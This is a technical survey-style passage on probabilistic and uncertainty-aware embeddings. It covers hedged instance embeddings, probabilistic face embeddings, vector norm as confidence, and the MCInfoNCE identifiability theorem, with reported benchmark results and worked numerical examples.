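Suppose a cloud is split evenly between two places 3 apart, with $a = b = 2$. Half the time, two points drawn from it come from the same place and match with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. Otherwise, they are 3 apart and match with probability $\sigma(-4) = 0.02$. The average is 0.45, so $\eta$ is about 0.55. For a very tight cloud, the match probability is 0.88, so $\eta$ is about 0.12.

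With these settings, the score $\eta$ cannot fall below 0.12, because even two identical points match with probability 0.88. A point embedding would have $\eta = 0.12$ for every image, ambiguous or clear.

Self-mismatch depends more on the number of distinct readings than on how far apart they are. Moving the two places from 3 to 6 apart raises $\eta$ only from 0.55 to 0.56, although the variance quadruples. A cloud spread evenly over ten distant places, as for a completely hidden digit, would have an $\eta$ of about 0.91. Self-mismatch is therefore suitable for detecting whether an image could be confused with something else, but less suitable if some confusions are much worse than others.

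### The experiment with two-digit numbers

For their experiments, Oh and colleagues built N-digit MNIST, a dataset in which each image shows $N$ handwritten digits side by side, taken from the standard MNIST collection. Every number is a class, so two digits give 100 classes. They partly covered 20% of the digits during training and used a small network with two or three embedding dimensions.

The verification metric was average precision, which scores a ranking of image pairs by match probability and reaches 100% if every matching pair ranks above every non-matching one. With two-digit images and two-dimensional embeddings, average precision on corrupted images was 88.0% for point embeddings, 90.7% for one Gaussian and 91.2% for two.

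In the identification test, each query was classified by a majority vote among the stored images nearest to it. Accuracy improved much more here, from 58.3% with points to 76.0% with one Gaussian and 75.7% with two. But the queries were clean, and only the stored images were corrupted. A query also counted as wrong unless more than half of its neighbours shared its class, even if that class was the most common among them.

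When the right class only had to be the most common one, hedging raised identification accuracy from 76.2% to 81.6%, and from 43.5% to 49.9% with corrupted queries. These are gains of 5 or 6 percentage points instead of 18. Much of the 18-point gain therefore comes from queries for which the point embedding already made the right class the most common one.

The second Gaussian made little difference, even though the earlier example needed two peaks to rank the readings correctly. One possible reason is that the encoder also learns where to place each number, so it can put numbers that people often confuse next to each other, where a single Gaussian covers them well.

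Self-mismatch, $\eta$, was correlated with performance on both tasks, so a high value was a useful warning of errors. It worked less well for classes absent from the training data, because a model can learn that a covered 1 looks like a covered 4 only from examples of both. This weakness matters for retrieval systems, which often have to handle new classes.

### What happens with more dimensions

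These gains come from embedding spaces much smaller than those in common use. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that point embeddings also did almost perfectly once they had more dimensions, which weakens the claim that an encoder needs a distribution to handle ambiguous inputs.

Geometry explains part of the result. In two dimensions, 100 classes are crowded together, and another number may well lie at the midpoint between 17 and 47. In nine dimensions, ten digits can all be the same distance $s$ from one another, so 18 dimensions are enough to do this separately for the left and right digits. The midpoint between 17 and 47 is then $0.5s$ from each of them, $0.87s$ from 27 and 37, and at least $1.1s$ from any number that does not end in 7. Because the midpoint is closer to the two possible readings than to any other number, a system that only compares distances can find them.

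Zucchet and colleagues' result that softmax classifiers need four dimensions to represent pairs of readings supports the same conclusion. Their theorem does not cover HIB's distance-based probabilities, but both arguments suggest that Oh and colleagues tested hedging in the setting where point embeddings are weakest.

A later replication gives figures for higher dimensions. An, Jammalamadaka and Chong (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Information Bottleneck for Uncertainty-aware Stochastic Embedding*, trained HIB again on two-digit images. Its average precision was:

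| Dimensions | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.5% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 98.0% | 86.1% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 88.8% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 93.1% |

Going from 2 to 100 dimensions improved the result on corrupted images by 9 points, more than three times the gain from hedging in Oh and colleagues' two-dimensional test. Corrupted images still caused errors in 100 dimensions, as expected if some are too corrupted for anyone to read. An and colleagues did not include point embeddings in this comparison, so it does not show whether clouds still help with that many dimensions.

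The stronger argument for HIB is therefore the uncertainty score, and for large embeddings the important question is whether that score is reliable.

### Results on photographs

Karpukhin and colleagues compared HIB with five point-embedding methods on four collections of photographs, using 128-dimensional embeddings and classes absent from training. To test the uncertainty estimates, they cropped the photographs by random amounts and computed the rank correlation between each method's confidence and the crop size. They derived confidence from the entropy of the predicted distribution, not from self-mismatch. As a simple alternative, they used the length of a point encoder's output vector before scaling.

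| Photographs | HIB, Recall@1 | Point methods, Recall@1 | HIB confidence and crop size | Vector length and crop size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 39.6% | 63.3–75.7% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Birds | 43.3% | 49.3–61.0% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Clothes | 52.6% | 67.5–87.5% | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Online products | 55.3% | 49.6–67.4% | 0.20 | 0.43 |

HIB retrieved the right class less often than every point method on three of the four collections. On all four, its confidence also predicted crop size less well than vector length did, even though vector length needs no extra training.

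HIB's poor retrieval results may have little to do with the clouds. Ranking images by the distance between cloud centres gave the same retrieval precision, to the first decimal place, as averaging distances over samples from the clouds. HIB's loss is computed on one pair at a time, while several of the point methods learn from all the classes together, and this may explain much of the gap. HIB did better at verification. Its accuracies of 80% to 92% were within the range of the point methods on three collections and slightly below it on the birds. A point version of HIB with the same pairwise loss would be a fairer baseline, but Karpukhin and colleagues did not include one.

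They also measured how accurately a threshold on confidence could identify queries with a wrong nearest neighbour. For HIB on the cars, the accuracy was 60.2%, about the same as the 60.4% from calling every result an error. Confidence was somewhat more useful on the clothes, where the accuracy was 57.1%, against 52.6% for calling every result correct.

An and colleagues also tried HIB on person re-identification (finding the same pedestrian in images from different cameras) but could not get meaningful results.

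### Changing the bottleneck

Several later methods keep the idea of a cloud but replace the KL term. An and colleagues object that the standard normal reference distribution is arbitrary, since there is no particular reason for embeddings to follow it. They also found that a digit classifier trained with the usual bottleneck gave smaller variances to more uncertain images, when it should have given them larger ones.

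A two-class classifier shows how this can happen. If it gives the first class probability $p = \sigma(z)$, the second derivative of its loss with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, whatever the correct label. This is 0.25 for an image at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 for one at $p = 0.99$. The loss curves more sharply around the uncertain image, so the formula for the best cloud gives that image a narrower cloud. At $\beta = 0.01$, the variances are roughly 0.04 for the uncertain image and 0.5 for the certain one. HIB's loss depends on distances and does not have to behave this way. On the digit pairs, its clouds did spread out for ambiguous images. But a bottleneck loss alone doesn't guarantee that a wide cloud means an uncertain image.

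An and colleagues' maximum-entropy bottleneck accepts the reversed meaning. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy between the cloud and the reference distribution minus the cloud's own entropy, which measures how spread out it is. Their method drops the cross-entropy and keeps the entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y|z)\big] - \beta\, H(Z|x)$$

Here $q(y|z)$ is the probability of the correct label $y$, and $H(Z|x)$ is the entropy of the cloud for image $x$. The loss rewards the widest cloud that still leads to correct predictions. A clear image far from other classes can have a very wide cloud, while an image near a class boundary needs a narrow one, so high entropy means high confidence. The cloud now describes how far the embedding can move before the prediction gets worse, and no longer the positions the image might have.

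This worked well for rejecting doubtful inputs. On single handwritten digits, removing the 10% of images with the lowest confidence more than halved the error rate, and removing half of the images reduced it to about 0.1%. In person re-identification, the method improved mean average precision over a point encoder on three datasets, from 75.7% to 79.7%, from 39.7% to 44.8% and from 34.8% to 37.6%. The ranking used only the cloud centres, so this improvement came from how the noise and the entropy term affected training.

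An and colleagues also added the entropy term to HIB. On corrupted two-digit images, HIB scored 84.0% without the term and 83.6% with it in two dimensions, and 93.1% without it and 93.6% with it in 100 dimensions. These differences are within the variation between training runs. With three digits and 100 dimensions, the improvement was clearer, from 95.2% to 96.8%.

*Confidence Optimization for Probabilistic Encoding* (Xia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar change for text classification. It replaced the KL term with one that directly rewards larger variances, and added a separate loss that pulls each cloud towards the centre of its correct class. Across seven tasks with social media posts, the simpler variance term performed about as well as the KL term. Keeping the clouds from collapsing may therefore matter more than using the standard normal as a reference distribution.

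*A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) uses the bottleneck to estimate a different kind of uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty. Its Distance Aware Bottleneck learns a codebook, a compressed summary of all the training inputs, and measures how far a new input is from it. A large distance indicates high epistemic uncertainty, so a blurred photograph could still get a low uncertainty score if the training set contained many similar blurred images.

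## Face recognition and image retrieval: learned variances and vector length

HIB compares two images by sampling points from their distributions, which its encoder has to learn during training. Researchers in face recognition already had accurate encoders and wanted to keep them. In *Probabilistic Face Embeddings*, Shi and Jain (2019) left a trained encoder unchanged, added a variance to each embedding and derived a formula that compares two distributions without sampling. A later method for image retrieval takes the uncertainty from the length of the encoder's output vector, so it needs no separate variance.

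### Blurred faces that resemble each other

Shi and Jain first tested how point embeddings fail. They took a sharp photograph of each person in the standard Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset and damaged it with blur, noise or a covered area. As the damage increased, the cosine similarity between a photograph and its damaged version fell to 0, while the similarity between damaged photographs of different people rose to 1. The encoder apparently maps all unreadable faces to the same region of the sphere.

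A system that accepts every pair above a similarity threshold will then wrongly accept two blurred photographs of different people (an impostor pair) and wrongly reject a sharp and a blurred photograph of the same person (a genuine pair). Shi and Jain found both errors in IJB-A, a collection with more varied image quality. The most similar impostor pairs consisted of poor images, and the least similar genuine pairs mostly combined a good image with a poor one.

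### The mutual likelihood score

A probabilistic face embedding (PFE) is a Gaussian with diagonal covariance. Its mean is the vector from the frozen encoder, and a two-layer network predicts a variance for each coordinate. The network takes as input the features from which the encoder computes the embedding, so it can use signs of poor image quality that are missing from the embedding itself.

To compare two images, Shi and Jain compute how likely it is that both show the same latent vector. The logarithm of this likelihood is the mutual likelihood score:

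$$s(x_1, x_2) = \log \int p(z|x_1)\,p(z|x_2)\,dz = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{l}\left[\frac{(\mu_{1l}-\mu_{2l})^2}{\sigma_{1l}^2+\sigma_{2l}^2} + \log(\sigma_{1l}^2+\sigma_{2l}^2)\right] - \text{const}$$

Here $l$ runs over the coordinates. The first term in the bracket is a squared distance that counts uncertain coordinates less. The second lowers the score when the variances are large. The constant is the same for every pair. Without it, the scores for a single coordinate are:

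| Variances of the two images | Means 0 apart | Means 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 (both sharp) | +0.80 | −1.70 |
| 0.1 and 1 (one blurred) | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 1 (both blurred) | −0.35 | −0.60 |

Moving the means one unit apart lowers the score by 2.5 for two sharp images but by only 0.25 for two blurred ones, so blurred pairs get less extreme scores in both directions. This addresses both errors. Blurred photographs of two strangers with the same embedding score −0.35, far below a sharp match, and a sharp and a blurred photograph of one person at distance 1 score −0.50, whereas two sharp photographs at that distance would score −1.70. If every image had the same variance in every coordinate, the score would rank pairs exactly as squared distance does.

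The score was new only in its application to single photographs of faces. *Fast and Reliable Probabilistic Face Embeddings in the Wild* (2021) points out that it is identical to the expected likelihood kernel that Vilnis and McCallum had used earlier for their Gaussian word embeddings.

During training, the variance network maximises the average score over genuine pairs. Suppose that, in one coordinate, the two variances in each of a group of pairs add up to $v$, and the squared difference between the means averages $D$. The average score for the group is then highest at $v = D$. The network therefore learns how far apart photographs of the same person usually lie, without needing the true latent vectors. But the variance also covers anything else that moves a person's embedding, such as ageing or an unusual pose that the encoder handles badly, so it doesn't measure only missing information.

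Freezing the means matters because training uses no impostor pairs. If the encoder could change, it could get excellent scores by giving every face the same embedding.

### Merging several photographs

Face recognition systems often have several photographs of a person, or a whole video, and need one embedding for all of them. If the photographs are independent observations of the same latent vector, Bayes' rule gives the merged distribution. For one coordinate it is a Gaussian with

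$$\frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \hat\mu = \sum_i \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\sigma_i^2}\,\mu_i$$

Each photograph counts in proportion to its precision, the inverse of its variance. If a sharp photograph has mean 2 and variance 0.1, and two blurred ones each have mean 5 and variance 1, their precisions are 10, 1 and 1. The merged mean is then 2.5, while a plain average would be 4. The merged variance is 0.083, slightly lower than that of the sharp photograph alone.

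Video frames are far from independent. The formula would give ten nearly identical blurred frames, each with variance 1, a merged variance of 0.1, as if together they were as good as a sharp photograph. For each coordinate, Shi and Jain therefore use the smallest variance among the images instead, and they leave a better treatment of the dependence to future work.

### Results on faces

Shi and Jain added variances to encoders with three network architectures and four training losses, and tested each combination on four benchmarks. The mutual likelihood score beat cosine similarity in 45 of the 48 comparisons. Many of the gains were small because the encoders were already close to perfect on easy photographs. On IJB-A, the best encoder recognised 84.7% of genuine pairs with point embeddings and 87.6% with distributions, at a threshold that accepted 0.1% of impostor pairs.

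The gains were much larger on IJB-C, an extension of IJB-A, when the threshold was strict. These are the shares of genuine pairs that the system accepted:

| Impostor pairs accepted | Points | Precision-weighted merging | Merging and mutual likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 70.1% | 83.1% | 89.6% |
| 0.1% | 93.6% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 1% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 97.2% |

This pattern makes sense if blurred images of different people are among the most similar impostor pairs. A strict threshold has to be higher than the scores of nearly all impostor pairs, so lowering the scores of the blurred ones allows a lower threshold, and the system accepts many more genuine pairs. At lenient thresholds, merging brings most of the benefit and the score adds nothing.

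Results on surveillance video differ similarly between rankings and thresholds. In searches of a gallery of good photographs, the correct person ranked first 50.0% of the time with points, 53.4% with merging and 50.2% with merging and the score. When the system also had to recognise that some people were not in the gallery, with false matches for 1% of them, the three methods identified 7.2%, 10.5% and 31.9% respectively. In a single search, the query's variances are the same for every candidate and the gallery images are all fairly certain, so the score changes the ranking little. The variances help a lot with a threshold because it has to work for both sharp and blurred queries.

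On MegaFace, identification accuracy fell slightly, from 79.4% to 79.0%. Shi and Jain attribute this to the benchmark's design. Both images in each genuine pair are good, and at most one image in each impostor pair is poor, so neither of the two errors can occur.

A system can also use the variances to decide which images to reject. When Shi and Jain discarded the least certain photographs and compared the rest by ordinary cosine similarity, accuracy improved more than when they discarded photographs based on a face detector's score. Using the variances in the comparison itself added little time (15 nanoseconds per comparison instead of 4), but a gallery has to store twice as many numbers per face.

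### Vector length as concentration

Kirchhof, Roth and colleagues (2022) worked on general image retrieval in *A Non-isotropic Probabilistic Take on Proxy-based Deep Metric Learning*. They started from a loss that gives each class a learned vector, called a proxy, and trains the encoder to place each image closer to its own class's proxy than to the others. They then replaced both the image embeddings and the proxies with distributions on the sphere.

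Each image gets a von Mises-Fisher distribution. Its mean direction $\mu$ is the direction of the encoder's output vector, and its concentration $\kappa$ is the vector's length before scaling, so the encoder needs no additional output. For example, an output of (3, 4) has direction (0.6, 0.8) and $\kappa = 5$.

The classes have a more flexible distribution, the non-isotropic von Mises-Fisher distribution, which has a separate concentration for each dimension. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of cardinals, whose males and females differ greatly in body colour but hardly in beak shape, so the class should be wide in some directions and narrow in others. The formula stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid before measuring angles. Its normalising constant is a heuristic, so the result may not be an exact probability density.

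The expected likelihood kernel then compares an image with a class. For two ordinary von Mises-Fisher distributions, its logarithm is

$$\log C(\kappa_1) + \log C(\kappa_2) - \log C\big(\|\kappa_1\mu_1 + \kappa_2\mu_2\|\big)$$

where $C$ is the normalising constant of the distribution. In three dimensions, with $\kappa = 10$ for both distributions, this is −0.23 if they point the same way and −2.76 if they are 60 degrees apart. With $\kappa = 1$, the values are −2.26 and −2.40. As with the Gaussian version, the angle matters much less when both sides are uncertain. *DenseFace* (2026) still matches faces with this formula, but takes $\kappa$ from how densely other embeddings surround a face.

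No such formula exists for the non-isotropic distribution. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore draw points from the image's distribution and average the density of the class distribution at those points. Two to five points were enough, and using that many lengthened training by less than 25%.

On classes absent from training, Recall@1 rose from 63.2% to 64.8% for birds and from 78.8% to 82.1% for cars. On online products it rose only from 76.2% to 76.6%. That dataset has about five photographs per class, too few to estimate the shape of a class well.

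Image uncertainty accounts for only a small part of these gains. In a separate comparison of distance functions, non-isotropic class distributions added 2.1 points on birds and 1.7 on cars while images were still represented as point embeddings. Also using the image's vector length added another 0.6 and 0.3 points.

### Larger gradients for certain images

The uncertainty plays no role at test time, because Kirchhof and colleagues search by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Any benefit must come from how the lengths change training. Their analysis uses squared distance between unscaled vectors, a simpler loss that also depends on length and did about as well as the kernel with ordinary von Mises-Fisher distributions. If the image's vector has length $\kappa_z$ and the correct proxy has length $\kappa_p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to their cosine similarity has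 the size

$$\frac{2\kappa_p\kappa_z}{t}\,(1 - P)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class and $t$ is the temperature. The factor $\kappa_z$ gives images with long vectors more weight.

The length also affects $P$, because longer vectors make the model's probabilities more extreme. With two classes, $t = 1$ and both proxies of length 1, the derivative is:

| Cosine similarity to correct and wrong class | Image vector of length 1 | Image vector of length 4 |
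|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.66 | 7.99 |

A high-certainty image that the model already classifies correctly has almost no effect on training. The extra weight goes to high-certainty images that the model gets wrong or cannot decide on. This seems sensible, since a clear photograph in the wrong place is good evidence that the embedding space needs to change. Kirchhof adds in his thesis that the weighting reduces the influence of poor or possibly mislabelled images. For mislabelled images, this should work only if their vectors are short, because a sharp photograph with a wrong label could get the largest gradient.

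Search results got worse when Kirchhof and colleagues took vector length into account. Ranking images by the distance between unscaled vectors lowered Recall@1 by up to 5.3 points. Two photographs of the same car can have vectors of different lengths because one is clearer, and this distance counts that difference in clarity as a difference in content. A search with the expected likelihood kernel might still do better.

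### The same pattern in other methods

Karpukhin and colleagues compared several of these methods on image collections of cars, birds, clothes and online products. Even with the mutual likelihood score, PFE's Recall@1 was 0.2 to 0.4 points below the baseline point encoder's on all four collections. This agrees with the surveillance results, where the score hardly helped with ranking.

Data Uncertainty Learning (DUL, 2020), a successor to PFE, trains the means together with the variances. One version draws a random point from each image's Gaussian and computes an ordinary classification loss for it. Using the cosine similarity between means, this version reached a Recall@1 of 88.9% on clothes and 68.8% on products, against 87.5% and 67.4% for the best point encoder. Switching to the mutual likelihood score lowered its mean average precision on all four collections, for instance from 39.4%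 to 37.9% on products. Here too, the variances helped during training but not in the search itself.

The variances still contained information about image quality. For a second version of DUL, which trains each image's Gaussian to give high probability to a fixed centre of its class, rank correlations between confidence and crop size ranged from 0.51 to 0.66. PFE reached 0.60 on cars but did no better than plain vector length on the other three collections.

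Predicting retrieval errors was harder. On the same threshold test as HIB, PFE was only 0.4 to 2.8 points more accurate than calling every result correct. Karpukhin and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot predict errors accurately. But rejecting a group of images raises accuracy on this test only if more than half of them are errors, so a score can rank errors fairly well and still barely improve on that baseline. When Karpukhin and colleagues removed the images with the lowest confidence scores and measured retrieval on the rest, most probabilistic methods did better than the point encoders at high removal rates.

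### Ambiguity or a by-product of training

Vector length could plausibly track ambiguity because, as Scott, Gallagher and Mozer argued in 2021, an embedding is a sum of vectors for the features visible in the image. If an image shows four features of the same class, each contributing a vector of length 1 in the same direction, the sum has length 4. If two of the features instead indicate another class, and their vectors are at right angles to the other two, the sum has length of about 2.8.

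The photographs that Kirchhof and colleagues examined fit this account. Many of the car images with the shortest vectors had characteristic parts of the car cropped out, and others showed several distracting objects. Those with the longest vectors had good lighting and a helpful camera angle. The difference also appeared within single classes, so it can't be due only to some cars having a more distinctive design. Images that an ordinary point encoder had classified correctly also had longer vectors on average.

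Kirchhof later conceded in his thesis that other side effects of training could have influenced the lengths. Citing 2023 work by Kang and colleagues, he also reported a suspicion that vector length is merely a by-product of training with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. This objection applies less to the kernel. In 2023, Kirchhof and colleagues found that when a separate network produced $\kappa$, training with the kernel ordered known concentrations well, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

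Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, explain how such a by-product arises. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so its gradient is always at a right angle to the embedding, and a step in that direction makes the vector longer. For example, a vector of length 5 that moves sideways by 1 ends up with length $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. Kinds of images that are common in training get more such steps, so their vectors should grow more. In practice, all embeddings depend on the same network weights, and a penalty on large weights pulls the lengths down again, but in simulations vectors were still longer in dense regions of the embedding space and for frequent classes.

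The size of the gradient is $\sin\varphi/\|z\|$ for a positive pair at angle $\varphi$, so images with long vectors receive smaller gradients. This is compatible with the 2022 result because Draganov and colleagues differentiate with respect to the embedding, while Kirchhof and colleagues differentiate with respect to the cosine similarity. Converting the derivative with respect to cosine similarity into one with respect to the embedding requires dividing by $\kappa_z$, which cancels the factor $\kappa_z$ in the squared-distance loss. At the same angle and the same $P$, long and short vectors then receive gradients of equal size, whereas cosine similarity gives long vectors smaller ones. The squared-distance loss therefore gives images the encoder is certain about more weight than ordinary cosine training does.

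Vector length can be informative even when it is a by-product of training. Draganov and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and part of ImageNet, then sorted the images by vector length. Nearest-neighbour classification was more accurate for images with longer vectors. On CIFAR-10H, annotators also agreed more about these images.

Vectors also tend to be shorter for unfamiliar images. Encoders trained on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 gave shorter vectors to images from the other dataset. If length measured only the ambiguity of the images, the same dataset should have had the shorter vectors both times. Vector length therefore mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and a sharp photograph of a rare animal may get a shorter vector than a blurred image of a type common in the training data.

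This limits the use of vector length on new kinds of images. In *URL*, Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) describe transferring uncertainty estimates to unseen datasets as an open challenge for all the methods they tested. The problem also arose in *AFID* (2026), a system for identifying fingermarks. Its training loss lengthens the vectors of recognisable prints, and vector length increased with print quality. Length was a weaker signal of quality for fingermarks because public training collections contain few of them, so the system also uses a second network, trained on quality scores from ten human examiners.

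## MCInfoNCE: when a learned variance is provably the right one

Hedged embeddings, probabilistic face embeddings and vector length all give each image a measure of uncertainty, which often rises as image quality falls. But none of these methods guarantees that the uncertainty has the right size. Kirchhof recalls being asked at his conference poster in 2022 how he knew the variances were correct. In 2023, he, Kasneci and Oh answered with a training loss called Monte Carlo InfoNCE (MCInfoNCE) and proved that, under certain assumptions, it recovers every image's uncertainty exactly.

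### What "correct" means for a latent uncertainty

For an image $x$, the encoder outputs a distribution over latent vectors, $Q(z|x)$. Kirchhof calls this distribution correct if it equals the posterior $P(z|x)$ of the process that made the image.

An encoder can rank all images correctly by ambiguity and still fail this standard if it makes every distribution twice as wide as it should be. An encoder that can output only one peak also fails when the posterior has two, however long it trains.

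Since nobody can observe the posterior $P(z|x)$ for a real photograph, a proof of correctness has to assume something about the generative process. Kirchhof and colleagues assume that the posterior for every image is a von Mises-Fisher distribution with some mean direction $\mu(x)$ and concentration $\kappa(x)$. A sharp photograph can have $\kappa = 100$ and a blurred one $\kappa = 10$, and the encoder has to find both values. Making the assumption about the posterior lets them avoid modelling the likelihood $P(x|z)$, which would have to cover blur, cropping and everything else that can happen to a picture.

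The rest of the assumed process produces the training pairs:

- It draws the latent vector $z$ of a reference image uniformly from the sphere.
- It draws the latent vector $z^+$ of a positive partner from a von Mises-Fisher distribution centred on $z$, with a fixed concentration $\kappa_{\text{pos}}$.
- It draws the latent vectors of the negatives uniformly from the sphere.
- It turns each latent vector into an image separately.

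The constant $\kappa_{\text{pos}}$ sets how similar two scenes must be to count as a positive pair, regardless of how clear the images are. The encoder learns only from the images and which of them form positive pairs.

### InfoNCE averaged over samples

MCInfoNCE applies InfoNCE to random points from the predicted distributions instead of point embeddings. Up to a constant, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{\kappa_{\text{pos}}\, z \cdot z^+}}{e^{\kappa_{\text{pos}}\, z \cdot z^+} + \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\kappa_{\text{pos}}\, z \cdot z_m^-}}\right]$$

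where $z$, $z^+$ and the $M$ negatives $z_m^-$ come from the distributions that the encoder predicts for their images. The constant $\kappa_{\text{pos}}$ takes the place of $1/\tau$, the inverse temperature in InfoNCE. If every predicted distribution shrinks to a point, the loss is ordinary InfoNCE.

The original loss of hedged embeddings takes the average outside the logarithm and needs the KL term to keep the distributions wide. MCInfoNCE takes the average inside the logarithm, so a distribution that is too narrow can have a higher loss than a wider one, and no KL term is needed.

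### Why pairs of images reveal ambiguity

The proof rests on a quantity that the training data do contain, namely how often two images occur as partners. Under the assumed process, image $x^+$ is a partner of image $x$ more often than chance by the factor

$$h(x, x^+) = S \iint P(z|x)\,P(z^+|x^+)\,P(z^+|z)\,dz^+\,dz$$

where $S$ is the area of the sphere. Kirchhof and colleagues call the integral the expected positivity. With the factor $S$, a value of 1 means that the two images are partners exactly as often as chance would have it.

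The first step of the proof shows that, with infinitely many negatives, MCInfoNCE is a cross-entropy between the true factors and those computed from the encoder's distributions $Q$, so the loss is smallest when the two sets of factors agree for every pair of images. This step assumes that the predicted distributions, averaged over all images, cover the sphere evenly. The predicted factors for any image then average to 1, so the encoder can't lower its loss by raising all of them.

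The second step shows that $h$ depends only on the angle between the two mean directions and on the two concentrations. Nothing else can matter, because a von Mises-Fisher distribution looks the same from every side of its mean. Here are some values for a sphere in three dimensions with $\kappa_{\text{pos}} = 20$:

| Concentrations of the two images | Same mean direction | Means 60° apart |
|---|---|---|
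| 100 and 100 (both sharp) | 28.6 | 0.02 |
| 100 and 10 (one blurred) | 12.5 | 0.51 |
| 10 and 10 (both blurred) | 8.1 | 1.07 |

Two sharp images are partners very often if they show the same thing and almost never if they don't. For two blurred images the factors are much closer to 1. To a good approximation, the three sources of spread add up, and $h$ behaves like a single von Mises-Fisher density whose concentration $\kappa_{\text{total}}$ satisfies

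$$\frac{1}{\kappa_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{\kappa(x)} + \frac{1}{\kappa(x^+)} + \frac{1}{\kappa_{\text{pos}}}$$

A point encoder cannot reproduce this table, because it would predict a factor of 40 for any image paired with an exact copy of itself, whether sharp or blurred.

The third step recovers the posteriors from the factors. For an image paired with itself, the angle is zero, so the factor depends only on $\kappa(x)$. It always rises with $\kappa(x)$, so each factor corresponds to only one concentration. In the table, 28.6 corresponds to $\kappa = 100$ and 8.1 to $\kappa = 10$. Once the concentrations are fixed, the factor for two different images rises with the cosine of the angle between their mean directions, so it determines that angle. If all the angles agree, the predicted mean directions can differ from the true ones only by a rotation of the whole sphere.

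### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem states that the encoder that minimises MCInfoNCE satisfies

$$\hat\mu(x) = R\,\mu(x), \qquad \hat\kappa(x) = \kappa(x)$$

for every image that can occur, where $R$ is the same orthogonal matrix for all images. Strictly, $R$ can be a rotation or a mirror image, which is why Mucsányi and colleagues write "up to a rotation and flip".

As with point embeddings, the rotation doesn't harm search, and it doesn't affect $\kappa$. But it does make single coordinates hard to interpret. *DSReg* (2026) points out that a rotation can mix all the latent variables, so even a perfectly recovered space need not have one coordinate for the animal's species and another for its pose.

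The guarantee needs all of the following:

- The latent space is a sphere, and latent vectors are spread evenly over it.
- The encoder's predicted distributions, averaged over all images, are also spread evenly over the sphere.
- Positive partners follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution around the reference, and $\kappa_{\text{pos}}$ is known.
- Every posterior is a von Mises-Fisher distribution, and the encoder outputs distributions of the same kind.
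- There are infinitely many negatives, and training reaches the global minimum of the exact loss.

In the limit of clear images, where $\kappa(x)$ grows without bound, the result becomes Zimmermann and colleagues' 2021 theorem for point embeddings. The MCInfoNCE theorem covers only the sphere, but the older theorem also has a version for latent spaces that are not spheres. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) explains that this version replaces cosine similarity with a distance and recovers the latent vectors up to an affine map, which can stretch and shift the space as well as rotate it.

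Of these assumptions, the known $\kappa_{\text{pos}}$ probably matters most for the size of the uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues note that in practice it is a temperature that the researcher tunes. By the approximation above, a wrong value shifts every prediction. If the true value is 20 and the researcher sets it to 40, the encoder has to account for the missing spread by widening the images' own distributions. It would predict 8.9 for images whose true $\kappa$ is 10, and about 44 for those whose true $\kappa$ is 100. The images would still be ranked correctly by uncertainty, even though the predicted values are wrong. So on real photographs, where no true $\kappa_{\text{pos}}$ is available, the theorem gives little reason to trust the absolute value of $\kappa$.

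The proof also assumes that the process turns each latent vector into an image separately. Two crops of one blurred photograph violate this, since the blur affects both. So do two crops of the half-hidden number that could read 17 or 47. If the number is paired only with other crops of the same picture, it never appears with a clear 17 or a clear 47, so the pairs don't show that it could be either. The pairs have to come from a source that sometimes links the ambiguous image to one reading and sometimes to the other, such as labels from several people.

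### A test with known posteriors

Kirchhof and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data for which they knew every posterior. In place of images, they used lists of ten random numbers. Two small networks with random weights assigned each list a concentration and a mean direction on a ten-dimensional sphere. The researchers generated pairs from these posteriors and trained two new networks to predict the directions and concentrations from the pairs alone.

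Cosine similarities between predicted mean directions had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true similarities. Predicted concentrations had a rank correlation with the true ones of 0.82 on ambiguous data ($\kappa$ between 16 and 32) and 0.64 on clearer data ($\kappa$ between 64 and 128). When the process lost no information, the predicted concentrations grew towards infinity, as they should.

The predicted values of $\kappa$ were much less accurate than their order. On the clearer data, their root mean square error was 125 because the encoder was badly overconfident, whereas always predicting 96, the middle of the true range, would never have been off by more than 32. On the ambiguous data, the error was 6.2, still worse than the error of about 4.6 from always predicting 24 if the true values were spread evenly over their range. The errors were this large even though Kirchhof and colleagues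 had scaled the network before training so that its first outputs already lay in the true range. The experiment therefore supports the claim that MCInfoNCE orders images correctly, but not Kirchhof's later summary that the predicted distributions were "indeed equal" to the true ones.

Kirchhof and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to sampling. The exact loss contains an average over infinitely many points, which training replaces with an average over a limited number. The logarithm of such an average is too low in expectation, which makes the loss too high, especially when the points vary a lot. Suppose one encoder's distribution is so narrow that the fraction in the loss is always 0.5, while a wider one gives 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. Both have an exact loss of 0.69. With a single sample, the average loss of the wide distribution is 1.20, and with 16 samples it is about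 0.71. Training on few samples therefore favours distributions that are too narrow.

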